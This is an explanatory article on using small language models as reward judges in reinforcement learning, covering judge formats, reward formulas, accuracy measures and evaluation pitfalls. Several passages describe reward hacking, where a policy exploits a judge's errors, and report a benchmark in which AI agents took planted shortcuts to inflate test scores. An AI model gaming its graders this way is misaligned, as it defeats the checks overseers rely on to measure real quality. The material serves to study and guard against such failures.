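# Small language models as judges for reinforcement learning rewards: reliability and the limits of accuracy

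## How a language model's verdict becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers improve a language model after it has learned to predict text. The model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to a prompt, and each response receives a numerical reward. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's weights to make responses with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely. The cycle repeats with new prompts, typically for fifty to several hundred steps.

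On some tasks a program can work out the reward: it compares a final answer with the known one, or runs tests on a piece of code. No program can do this for an essay, a medical consultation or a legal draft, so developers often have a second language model, the judge, read each response and supply the reward. A small judge has up to about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model; the largest models have hundreds of billions or more). Small judges are cheap, and training needs a great many verdicts. Their verdicts can also be poor, which matters because the verdict is all that the optimiser has to go on. Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, in *RLLM*, write the standard objective as

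$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here x is a prompt from the training set D, y is a response that the policy π_θ samples, and r(x, y) is the reward. The second term is a penalty of strength β that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model, usually the policy before this training began. The penalty is optional, and Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) leave it out in *Thomson*, a technical report on a family of models from the information company Thomson Reuters. The formula has no term for whether y was in fact a good response. This ground truth affects training only to the extent that r tracks it.

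### Programs, reward models and judges

A judge is one of three common sources for r. The simplest is a rule-based program, or verifier, which returns a fixed positive reward if the final answer matches a reference answer and zero otherwise. The reference answer must be in a form that rules can compare, which isn't possible even for some mathematics problems. Whitehouse and colleagues call a mathematics problem hard to verify when no rule can determine whether two final answers are equivalent.

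Scalar reward models work from human preferences. Annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, y_c, and the worse one, y_r. Developers then train a network r_φ to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\varphi(x,y_c)-r_\varphi(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

which pushes the number for the preferred response above the number for the other. The finished network takes in a response and puts out a score, with no text in between.

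Unlike a scalar reward model, a judge is an ordinary language model with a prompt. It can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and a developer can change the standard by editing the prompt. Whitehouse and colleagues argue that scalar models are prone to reward hacking because they lack this reasoning step. In reward hacking, the policy's reward rises because of the scorer's mistakes while true quality stays flat or falls. They may be right, but their paper proposes a way of training judges, and a policy can exploit a judge's mistakes too.

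Real pipelines mix reward sources. In *Thomson*, programs check citation format and whether tool calls succeeded, while language model judges score legal drafting, relevance, and whether the cited documents support each claim.

Developers first used language models as judges to replace human annotators, whose comparisons are expensive to collect. Whitehouse and colleagues trace this approach, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, to work by Bai and colleagues in 2022 and by Lee and colleagues, which first circulated in 2023. In the early versions, a language model mostly compared pairs of responses, and developers trained a scalar reward model on its comparisons. Many current pipelines skip the separate reward model and use the judge's verdict on each new response directly.

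### What the judge sees and what it returns

The judge's input always contains the task and the response. A reference-based judge also gets a correct answer, so it only has to decide whether the response agrees with that answer. A reference-free judge gets no correct answer and must rely on its own knowledge. A rubric falls between the two. It is a list of written criteria, usually weighted, that the judge uses to check the response. A rubric can contain much of the answer (one criterion might name the exact mechanism that a correct explanation must mention) or almost none of it.

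Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) print their judge prompts in full in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. The default prompt contains the conversation and a single criterion, and asks for an explanation followed by a true-or-false field. Much of the prompt covers cases the judge could get wrong. A criterion with several requirements counts as met only if the response meets all of them. Examples that follow "such as" are optional. If the criterion describes a fault, like excessive length, "true" means the fault is present, so a good response should get "false".

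A judge can reliably grade only what it has the information to check. Chen and colleagues note that a judge without access to documents cannot reliably check whether a legal claim is correct. Their drafting and reasoning rubrics therefore grade the quality of the reasoning, while separate rewards, whose judges have the documents, cover correctness.

The most common verdict format for rubrics is a yes or no on each criterion. Zhang, Li and colleagues also test ratings from 0 to 10. In *Thomson*, judges score some criteria from 1 to 7 and rate others as satisfied, partially satisfied or violated. The judge may write a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all, and may assess one criterion per call or the whole rubric at once. These choices affect both the accuracy of the verdicts and the quality of the trained policy, and sometimes a choice that improves one worsens the other.

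All of those formats are pointwise, meaning the judge scores one response at a time. A pairwise judge sees two responses and either prefers one or scores both. A listwise judge sees a longer list. Comparison gives the judge something to measure each response against, but it takes more work. The exhaustive scheme in *RLLM* compares every pair of responses to a prompt in both orders, because judges tend to favour one position. With eight responses, that takes 56 calls. A second scheme in the paper picks one response at random as a pivot and compares each of the others with it in both orders, which takes 14 calls. A pointwise judge with no rubric needs eight.

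Pairwise verdicts also carry less information about each response than pointwise verdicts do. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a full set of pointwise verdicts determines which of two responses scores higher, but a preference alone does not show which criteria either response met.

### How the verdict leaves the model

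A readout is a way of getting a verdict from the judge after it has processed a prompt that ends by asking whether the response meets a criterion. There are at least three readouts, and Xie and colleagues compare them on the same underlying models.

With *generated text*, the judge writes its answer and a program searches the output for the verdict. The method works with any model, including one behind a commercial interface. Generating the text takes time, and sometimes the output does not fit the required format, so the program finds no verdict.

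With *token probabilities*, nobody asks the judge to write anything. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the developer can look up the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and take the difference of their logarithms:

$$\Delta=\log P(\text{Yes})-\log P(\text{No}),\qquad p=\sigma(\Delta).$$

If "Yes" has probability 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, then Δ is about 1.10 and p is 0.75. The remaining 0.2, on other tokens, does not affect either value. The result is a graded score, whereas generated text would give only a yes.

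A *classifier on activations*, or probe, predicts the verdict from the judge's activations, the numbers a model computes in its intermediate layers. Xie and colleagues freeze the judge's weights, take the activation vector at the last token in one chosen layer, and train a linear classifier to predict from it whether the response meets the criterion. Their training labels came from GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, so the probe learns to reproduce GPT-4o's verdicts, which may be wrong. GPT-4o serves here as a gold evaluator, a stronger model whose verdicts a study uses in place of ground truth.

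The choice of readout matters a great deal for small judges, since the same 1.7-billion-parameter model can appear nearly useless with one readout and quite capable with another.

### From verdicts to a reward

A rubric with m criteria produces m verdicts, and the optimiser needs one number. The usual rubric reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight:

$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j z_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j},$$

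where w_j is the weight of criterion j and z_j is 1 if the judge says yes and 0 if it says no. Take three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2. If the verdicts are yes, no and yes, the reward is (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

With a readout that gives probabilities, p_j replaces z_j. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 for the same three criteria give a reward of (4.5 + 1.2 + 1.6)/10 = 0.73. Using probabilities makes exact ties between responses rare. Yes-or-no verdicts on this rubric allow only seven distinct rewards, and a response that meets only the first criterion ties at 0.5 with one that meets only the other two.

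Studies differ in how they score criteria that describe faults. Zhang, Li and colleagues give such a criterion a negative weight and leave it out of the denominator. Xie and colleagues reword it as a criterion about avoiding the fault, and count its absolute weight in the denominator and, when the response avoids the fault, in the numerator. If the example also includes a fault of weight 4, the response scores 0.7 without the fault and 0.3 with it under the first rule, and 11/14 ≈ 0.79 and 7/14 = 0.5 under the second. The drop is larger under the first rule (0.4 against about 0.29) only because the second divides by a larger total; the fault's weight relative to the other criteria is the same under both.

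*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a method from Amazon for writing prompts and rubrics together, computes one rubric reward for general criteria such as safety and formatting and another for criteria specific to the prompt, then adds the two with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. For their drafting and reasoning tasks, Chen and colleagues use the geometric mean instead of a weighted average. Four criterion scores of 7, 7, 7 and 1 have an ordinary mean of 5.5 but a geometric mean of about 4.3, so a response can't easily make up for one low score with high scores elsewhere. A response that isn't the requested type of document gets zero, whatever its other scores.

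### From rewards to an update

Most of the studies here train the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. For each prompt the policy samples a group of responses, commonly four or eight. Each response's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

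Suppose four responses to one prompt earn rubric rewards of 0.7, 0.7, 0.2 and 1.0. The mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation is about 0.287. This calculation divides the sum of squared deviations by four before taking the square root; some software divides by three, which makes the advantages slightly smaller.

| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
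| 2 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.45 | −1.57 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 1.22 |

The update raises the probability of the tokens in response 4, slightly raises it for the first two responses, and lowers it for response 3. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, even those in a sentence that had nothing to do with the verdict. To keep any single update from changing the policy too much, the algorithm computes the ratio of a response's current probability to its probability when it was sampled, and clips that ratio. *Thomson* uses a closely related algorithm, group sequence policy optimisation. It has the same advantage formula as GRPO but computes the ratio over the whole response instead of token by token.

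A judge affects the policy only through how it ranks responses to the same prompt and how far apart it scores them. Adding the same amount to every reward in a group doesn't change the advantages, so a judge that is uniformly too generous does no harm by that alone. If every response in a group receives the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

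### How many verdicts a run needs

Suppose a modest training run lasts 200 steps, the policy writes 64 responses per step, and the rubric has 7.5 criteria on average. A judge that checks one criterion per call needs 64 × 7.5 × 200 = 96,000 calls. Checking all the criteria for a response in one call reduces this to 12,800 calls, each with a longer answer.

Actual runs can be bigger. The main experiment of Xie and colleagues uses eight prompts per step, four responses per prompt and 800 steps, on science questions with about 7.5 criteria each. Training a single policy of 4 billion parameters therefore takes 25,600 responses and roughly 192,000 verdicts. Comparing five judges means repeating the run for each one.

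Judging costs less than these counts suggest, at least for research-sized runs. *Autorubric* (2026) reports about $12 of judge costs for 50 training steps, with an average of 7.44 criteria per prompt and a preview version of Google's commercial model Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Xie and colleagues paid $14.53 to have GPT-4o label 3,000 responses. At that rate, labeling all 25,600 responses in their training run would have cost about $124. So price alone does not force a university group to use a small judge.

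Time and control are better reasons than dollar cost to use a small judge. Training waits while the judge works, unless the software runs the two at once. In the run by Xie and colleagues, even an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts spent a total of about 25 hours judging. A commercial judge also makes the experiment depend on a model version that the provider can withdraw, after which nobody can repeat the run exactly. The dollar cost grows with longer responses, longer rubrics and larger runs.

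### Judges in recent training pipelines

Judges in work published in 2026 vary widely in size. At the small end, Xu, Liu and colleagues fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family as the judge and use it to train a 7-billion-parameter policy (*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026). Chen and colleagues, whose policies have 35 and 397 billion parameters, use smaller judges for simple checks and stronger ones where better prompts and rubrics fail to make the scores consistent enough. *Rubricon* (2026), a method for generating rubrics automatically, relies on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a light commercial model from Google.

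The table lists five set-ups and what scored the final policy in each, since a gain means little unless the reader knows what measured it. "B" stands for billion parameters.

| Work | Judge during training | Policy | What scored the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6B to 8B | Qwen3, 4B | GPT-4o applying rubrics |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3B, or GPT-OSS, 20B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B, and Qwen3, 1.7B | GPT-OSS, 120B, applying rubrics |
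| Whitehouse and colleagues | Qwen3, 32B, with extra training as a judge | Qwen3, 1.7B | Mathematics and physics benchmarks; win rates on chat benchmarks |
| Zhang, Feng and colleagues | Qwen3, 235B | Qwen2.5, 32B | Claude Sonnet 4, rule-based checks or exact matching, depending on the benchmark |
| *Rubricon* | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Qwen3.5, 9B | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite applying rubrics by human experts |

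When the sizes of both models are public, the judge is usually larger than the policy, and Whitehouse and colleagues consider a substantial size gap essential. The exception is Xie and colleagues, who use judges of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters to train a policy of 4 billion.

The last column matters at least as much as the sizes, because in most rows another language model judges, for some or all of the results, whether the training worked. *Rubricon* uses the same model for the reward and for the final score. It helps that its final rubrics come from human experts and its test prompts are new, but a policy that had learned to exploit a bias in that judge could still benefit from it again in the evaluation.

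## Measuring whether a judge agrees with the truth

Before training starts, a developer can check how often the judge's verdicts are right. The developer samples responses from the policy, establishes the ground truth for each one, runs the judge on them with the settings it will use during training, and compares its verdicts with the ground truth.

The responses used to test a judge should come from the policy itself, because the judge's error rate depends on what it reads. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a language model judge decides whether the items that another model recommends exist in a catalogue. Compared with human labels, the judge was wrong on 2.3% of items for the MovieLens film catalogue, 7.5% for Yelp and 21.8% for Amazon.

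Ground truth can come from a checkable answer that the judge doesn't see, a test, the state of the environment after an agent has acted, or careful human review. Checkable answers are the easiest to obtain, but they exist mainly for tasks that don't need a judge, and a judge that is accurate on mathematics problems may not be accurate on essays. Human reviewers should not see the judge's verdict. The labeling form in the recommender study displayed it, and the paper concedes that this biases the human labels towards the judge.

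Testing a judge at its training settings means using the same prompt, readout, temperature (the amount of randomness in the output) and number of calls per response as in training. Chen and colleagues point out that training scores each response once, so a test that averages several scores hides noise that will be present in the update. The sample also needs several responses to each prompt, for reasons given below.

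### One thousand responses

Suppose 200 of 1,000 sampled responses are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the incorrect ones. Its true-positive rate is then 0.9 and its false-positive rate is 0.3.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Incorrect | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

The judge is right about 180 + 560 = 740 responses, an accuracy of 0.74. A judge that rejected every response would have a higher accuracy, 0.80, but would be useless as a reward because every response would get zero. This is the usual objection to accuracy when one class is rare, and *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on how to choose between judges, also raises it.

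Of the 420 responses that the judge accepts, only 180 (43%) are correct. The judge accepts 90% of the correct responses and 30% of the incorrect ones, but there are four times as many incorrect responses, so it accepts more of them (240) in total. Its rejections are much more reliable, since 560 of the 580 responses it rejects (97%) are incorrect.

Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that two labelers would reach by chance if each kept its own overall rate of saying yes. The judge says yes 42% of the time and the truth is yes 20% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.42 × 0.20 + 0.58 × 0.80 = 0.548, and

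$$\kappa=\frac{0.74-0.548}{1-0.548}\approx 0.42.$$

The judge that rejects everything gets a kappa of zero, which seems fair. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between verdict and truth, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0, is

$$r=(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{a(1-a)}}=0.6\sqrt{\frac{0.16}{0.2436}}\approx 0.49,$$

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates, π is the share of responses that are correct and a is the share that the judge accepts.

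Kappa and correlation share a problem with accuracy, which is that they change with π even when the judge doesn't. Here is the same judge, with the same two rates, on four sets of responses:

| Share correct | Accuracy | Accepted responses that are correct | Kappa | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.71 | 14% | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 43% | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 75% | 0.60 | 0.61 |
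| 80% | 0.86 | 92% | 0.58 | 0.58 |

If training moves a policy from 20% to 50% correct, kappa rises from 0.42 to 0.60 even though the judge is no better at grading the new responses. A developer could easily mistake this rise for an improvement in the judge. For the same reason, comparing kappa from a hard task with kappa from an easy one doesn't show which judge is better.

*Balanced Accuracy* recommends either the average of the true-positive rate and the true-negative rate (one minus the false-positive rate) or the equivalent Youden's J, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Here the average is 0.80 and J is 0.6. Neither depends on π, but both weight the two kinds of error equally, so they don't show which kind a judge is more prone to. A judge with a true-positive rate of 0.7 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 also has a J of 0.6, but on the original sample 64%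 of its accepted responses would be correct instead of 43%. Because false acceptances and false rejections affect training differently, it is better to report both rates.

For graded scores the usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a random correct response scores above a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. For a yes-or-no judge it equals balanced accuracy. (In the example, the judge accepts the correct response and rejects the incorrect one in 63% of such pairs and ties in 34%, and 0.63 + 0.17 = 0.80.)

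AUC uses only the order of the scores, so a judge can have a high AUC and still give nearly every response the same reward. Xie and colleagues found a similar problem with a classifier on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter judge. The classifier was accurate on a fixed test set. After using it to train a policy for 800 steps, they examined eight groups of four responses from that policy. Within every group, the rewards were almost constant and close to the maximum. The same type of classifier on a 1.7-billion-parameter judge gave more varied rewards. Eight groups is a small sample, and training a policy for high scores for 800 steps will raise its scores with any judge.

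Prompts can cause the same compression. *CogEvol* (2026), which describes a system that generates interactive learning pages, reports that its earlier judge prompts gave an untrained baseline an average score above 0.84 and scored nearly all pages within a narrow range. New prompts, chosen by the spread of their scores on held-out pages, improved the correlation with independent human ratings of 128 pages.

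### Recovering the true success rate

The judge accepts 42% of responses when 20% are correct. Its acceptance rate is a poor estimate of the policy's success rate, but if the two error rates are known the estimate is easy to fix. Acceptances come from correct responses at one rate and from incorrect responses at the other:

$$a=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\pi+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi=\frac{a-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}=\frac{0.42-0.30}{0.60}=0.20.$$

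Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form and notes that it requires the true-positive rate to exceed the false-positive rate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies the correction for language model judges, and its main illustration uses the same two rates. With these rates, the raw acceptance rate is too high when fewer than 75% of responses are correct and too low when more are. At exactly 75%, each 1,000 responses produce 75 false acceptances and 75 false rejections, so the acceptance rate is exactly right even though 15% of the verdicts are wrong. In the recommender study, 8 false positives and 16 false negatives partly cancelled out, shifting the measured rate by only four percentage points. Such cancellation can keep an average accurate, but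 it doesn't help a policy update, which uses the individual verdicts.

In practice the error rates come from a limited number of labels. If a developer labels 200 of the responses at random, about 40 will be correct. The 95% interval for the true-positive rate then runs from about 0.81 to 0.99, and for the false-positive rate from about 0.23 to 0.37. For the corrected success rate, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance

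$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\pi)\approx\frac{\dfrac{a(1-a)}{n}+(1-\pi)^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{m_0}+\pi^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2},$$

where n is the number of responses with only a judge's verdict, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labeled incorrect and correct responses. Judge verdicts are cheap, so let n be very large and the first term vanish. With m₀ = 160 and m₁ = 40, the standard error is 0.051 and the 95% interval is 0.10 to 0.30.

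That is not very good, because the developer could ignore the judge, count the correct responses among the 200 labels, and get a standard error of 0.028 and an interval of about 0.14 to 0.26. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge gives a better estimate than plain counting. If the true-positive and true-negative rates are equal, both must be above about 0.85, and even then the judge's estimate is better only for success rates around one half. With rates of 0.9 and 0.3, it is never better. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the responses of two anonymous models, and treated those votes as the truth. None of the seven met the condition there, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

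The correction is more attractive if the developer can measure the error rates once and use them for every later checkpoint without new labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states that this assumes the judge's error rates are the same for each policy. The correction still works if the share of correct responses changes, but not if the error rates change, which can happen because training pushes the policy towards whatever the judge accepts. Suppose the true success rate stays at 20% while the false-positive rate rises from 0.30 to 0.40. The acceptance rate rises to 0.50, and the correction with the old rates gives a success rate of 33%, an apparent gain of 13 points that is due entirely to judge error.

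The formula also fails when the two rates are close, because the denominator approaches zero, and when either rate is estimated from too few labels. In the recommender study, one catalogue had only three labeled items that were truly absent from it, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that looks for faults in a transaction agent's conversations and recognises roughly a fifth of the fault patterns. In one batch it flagged nothing. The correction can't recover the true fault rate from that zero, and without human labels the rate could be almost anything.

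### Pooled and within-prompt agreement

All the measures so far pool responses from many prompts. GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, and a judge can do well on the pooled measures while being useless for that comparison.

Suppose the 1,000 responses are eight responses to each of 125 prompts, and the policy gets all eight right on 25 easy prompts and all eight wrong on the other 100. The table of counts can be the same as before, which leaves accuracy, kappa and correlation unchanged. But no prompt has both a correct and an incorrect response, so whenever the judge gives different rewards to two responses to the same prompt, one of the two verdicts is wrong.

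Graded scores behave the same way. If two responses to an easy prompt have true quality 0.9 and 0.8, and two responses to a hard prompt have 0.3 and 0.2, a judge that scores them 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 has a pooled correlation of 0.95 with the truth, even though it scores the worse response higher on both prompts. Subtracting each prompt's mean from both the scores and the truth removes the effect of the prompt, and the resulting within-prompt correlation is −1.

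Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this gap on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four ordinary responses: two from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one from the same model with a different system prompt, and one from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored each response separately from 0 to 100. Best-of-N selection, here with N equal to four, kept the highest-scoring response and broke ties at random. The study used reference scores from the dataset as the truth, though Landesberg describes them as proxies for real quality.

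The pooled correlation was 0.47, which many teams would accept, but the correlation within prompts was 0.27. Using the judge to select responses achieved 21.0% of the possible improvement, which Landesberg calls the recovery, where 0% is a random choice and 100% is always picking the response with the best reference score. The judge picked the best response on 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for a random choice.

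The gap exists because scores vary mostly between prompts, which account for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Based on these shares, differences between responses to the same prompt contribute only about 0.06 of the 0.47 correlation. The rest reflects agreement between the two sets of scores about which prompts got better responses overall, which doesn't help choose between responses to the same prompt.

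The choice of test responses can inflate the numbers further. The dataset has a fifth, deliberately bad response for each prompt. With these responses included, the pooled correlation is 0.82 and recovery is 67.2%, although the judge is no better at telling the four ordinary responses apart.

Five other judges scored a shared sample of 500 prompts. None is small, and the smallest with a published size has 70 billion parameters.

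| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The gap also appears on 512 mathematics prompts with checkable answers, so the reference scores can't be its only cause. The pooled correlation there was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30 and recovery was 30%. The gap is smaller on these prompts, as expected, because 70% of the variation in correctness lies within prompts.

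The experiment most like GRPO drew all four responses from a single model, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 as the gold evaluator. The pooled correlation was 0.70, but the correlation within prompts was only 0.29, and recovery was 2.2%. The experiment used only 24 prompts, so the exact figures are unreliable.

Ties cause much of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on its 100-point scale, and 66.5% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt got equal scores, compared with 16.1% under the reference scores. Rescaling the scores afterwards doesn't help, because a transformation that preserves order can't separate tied responses. When Landesberg tried such transformations on the five judges, pooled correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery didn't improve.

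Asking the judge to compare responses directly, instead of scoring each one separately, gave mixed results. When GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs of responses, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, though 500 of those pairs included a deliberately bad response. When there were four responses and the judge compared every pair, recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts.

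Landesberg didn't train any policies. Best-of-N keeps one response, while GRPO uses the reward of every response in the group, so a tie at the top harms GRPO less. Zhang, Li and colleagues use two measures that suit GRPO better. The tie rate is the share of response pairs in a group that receive the same reward, and the group uniformity rate is the share of groups whose rewards are all equal. A group with rewards of 0.7, 0.7, 0.2 and 1.0 has one tied pair out of six and is not uniform. Neither measure compares the rewards with the truth, so a judge that assigned random numbers would do well on both, because it would produce almost no ties.

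### Noise in the judge's own scores

Many judges give different scores to the same response on different calls. Some of the spread of rewards in a group is therefore noise, which the optimiser can't separate from the rest. Chen and colleagues test for this when they choose judge models and prompts for *Thomson*. They take a fixed set of prompts with several responses each and have the judge score every response several times with identical settings.

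The variance of repeated scores for the same response, averaged over all responses, is the judge's noise, σ²_judge. They also compute σ²_adv, the expected variance of the rewards within a group when each response gets a single call, as in training. A single score is the response's average score plus independent noise, so the two variances add up, and subtraction leaves the stable differences between responses:

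$$\mathrm{SNR}^2=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{adv}}-\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{adv}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}-1.$$

For example, suppose the rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 0.20, and repeated scores of one response have a standard deviation of 0.15. The variances are 0.0400 and 0.0225, which leaves 0.0175 for stable differences between responses. The signal-to-noise ratio, calculated from standard deviations, is about 0.88, and 56% of the reward variance is noise. If a judge's scores have no stable relationship to the response, the expected ratio is zero.

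The test needs no labels, so the Thomson team can repeat it after every change to a prompt or model. They use it to reject bad configurations, and rely on comparisons with human experts to check whether a reward tracks quality. A judge that reliably prefers longer responses would easily pass the test. Chen and colleagues report that the ratio helped predict whether a reward went up during training, but a reward also goes up when the policy is exploiting the judge. The test is even less informative for readouts with no randomness, such as token probabilities and classifiers on activations. These return essentially the same score every time, so the measured noise is close to zero however wrong the scores are.

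Averaging scores from repeated calls reduces noise and breaks ties, but it can't correct a judge's stable errors. In a 500-prompt experiment by Landesberg, averaging five scores per response cut the share of prompts with a tie for the top score from 99% to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

*BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate mobile phones, reports a larger benefit. The developers saw the same run get different verdicts when it was judged more than once, and they rebuilt the judging procedure. The agent's success rate rose from 72.52% to 77.42%, which the report attributes to more accurate measurement of the same objective. But the new procedure judges each run five times and also requires all of its conditions to hold, whereas the old rules accepted a run that met any one of several conditions. Fewer false acceptances could therefore explain the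 gain as well as less noise could.

Some studies report consistency and agreement with people separately, which is good practice. In *Loupe* (2026), a judge assigns credit to each step taken by a video-generation agent. The judge's three scores for the same step were within 0.1 of each other 93.6% of the time, and its credit was within 0.1 of a human annotator's in 91.8% of 500 comparisons. The comparisons cover only 100 steps, each rated by five people. Both figures depend on how much the credits vary, since a judge that gave every step the same credit would be perfectly consistent.

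### When two judges agree

When human labels are scarce, a second judge can be used to check the first, but agreement between them does not guarantee that both are right. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually clear test of how much agreement shows. Seven AI agents worked on machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut that raises the public test score but fails on hidden data. Two strong judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then decided whether the agent's final solution in each of 1,258 runs was reward hacking.

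The judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.872. On the task where the data contained nothing to learn, agreement was still 86.4%, but kappa fell to 0.52. Claude flagged 11.7% of those runs and GPT-5.4 flagged 21.0%, so two judges flagging runs at random at those rates would agree about 72% of the time.

People also labeled 31 runs without seeing the judges' verdicts. Prasad and colleagues had picked mostly difficult runs, especially ones where the two judges disagreed. Excluding unclear cases, each judge matched the human label on 19 of 25 runs (76%). When the judges agreed, their shared verdict matched it on 18 of 23 (78%), so their agreement was hardly better evidence than one judge's verdict.

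The judges' accuracy over all 1,258 runs is probably higher than these numbers, because most runs were easier. The numbers are also imprecise, because the 95% interval for 19 out of 25 is roughly 57% to 88%. Still, in five of 23 cases, both judges gave the same answer and the human gave the other one. A third judge, GLM-5.2, agreed with GPT-5.4 on 96.4% of all runs and with Claude on 93.5%, but according to the paper it is not ground truth either.

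### What a gold evaluator can stand in for

A gold evaluator is also a judge, and although it is stronger than the small judge, it can still make mistakes. Those mistakes can make the small judge look better than it is if it makes the same ones, or worse if it doesn't.

In the earlier example of 1,000 responses, a gold evaluator that accepts 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the incorrect ones would accept 190 + 80 = 270 and have an accuracy of 91%. A study that treats its verdicts as the truth will measure the small judge's true-positive rate on those 270. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the small judge accepts 90% of the 190 correct responses and 30% of the 80 incorrect ones, or 171 + 24 = 195 in total, so its apparent true-positive rate is 0.72.

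Now suppose the small judge makes every mistake that the gold evaluator makes, plus others of its own. It accepts 260 of the 270, and only 160 of the 730 that the gold evaluator rejects.

| Small judge compared with | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Gold evaluator, unrelated errors | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Gold evaluator, shared errors | 0.96 | 0.22 |

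Every row uses the same small judge. Shared errors are more worrying, because a policy that learns to exploit them will score higher on both the training reward and the final evaluation.

A gold evaluator is still useful. It can score far more responses than people can, and it can expose a policy that has learned to exploit a quirk of the small judge, provided the gold evaluator doesn't share that quirk. It can also show when a small judge is a bad substitute for it. Landesberg compared two cheaper OpenAI models with GPT-5.2 as the gold evaluator. GPT-5-mini had a within-prompt correlation of 0.54 and a recovery of 52%, while GPT-4.1-nano had a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 and a recovery of 2%, despite a pooled correlation of 0.49. The comparison shows that GPT-4.1-nano is a poor substitute for GPT-5.2, but not how often GPT-5.2 is right.

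Like any judge, a gold evaluator can't verify a claim without the knowledge or documents needed to check it. It is also biased when comparing judges if one of them learned from it. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4o both to label their classifiers' training data and to score the policies, which could favour the classifiers over other readouts. Zhang, Li and colleagues used GPT-OSS models for the gold evaluator and one of their training judges, so the two may share errors.

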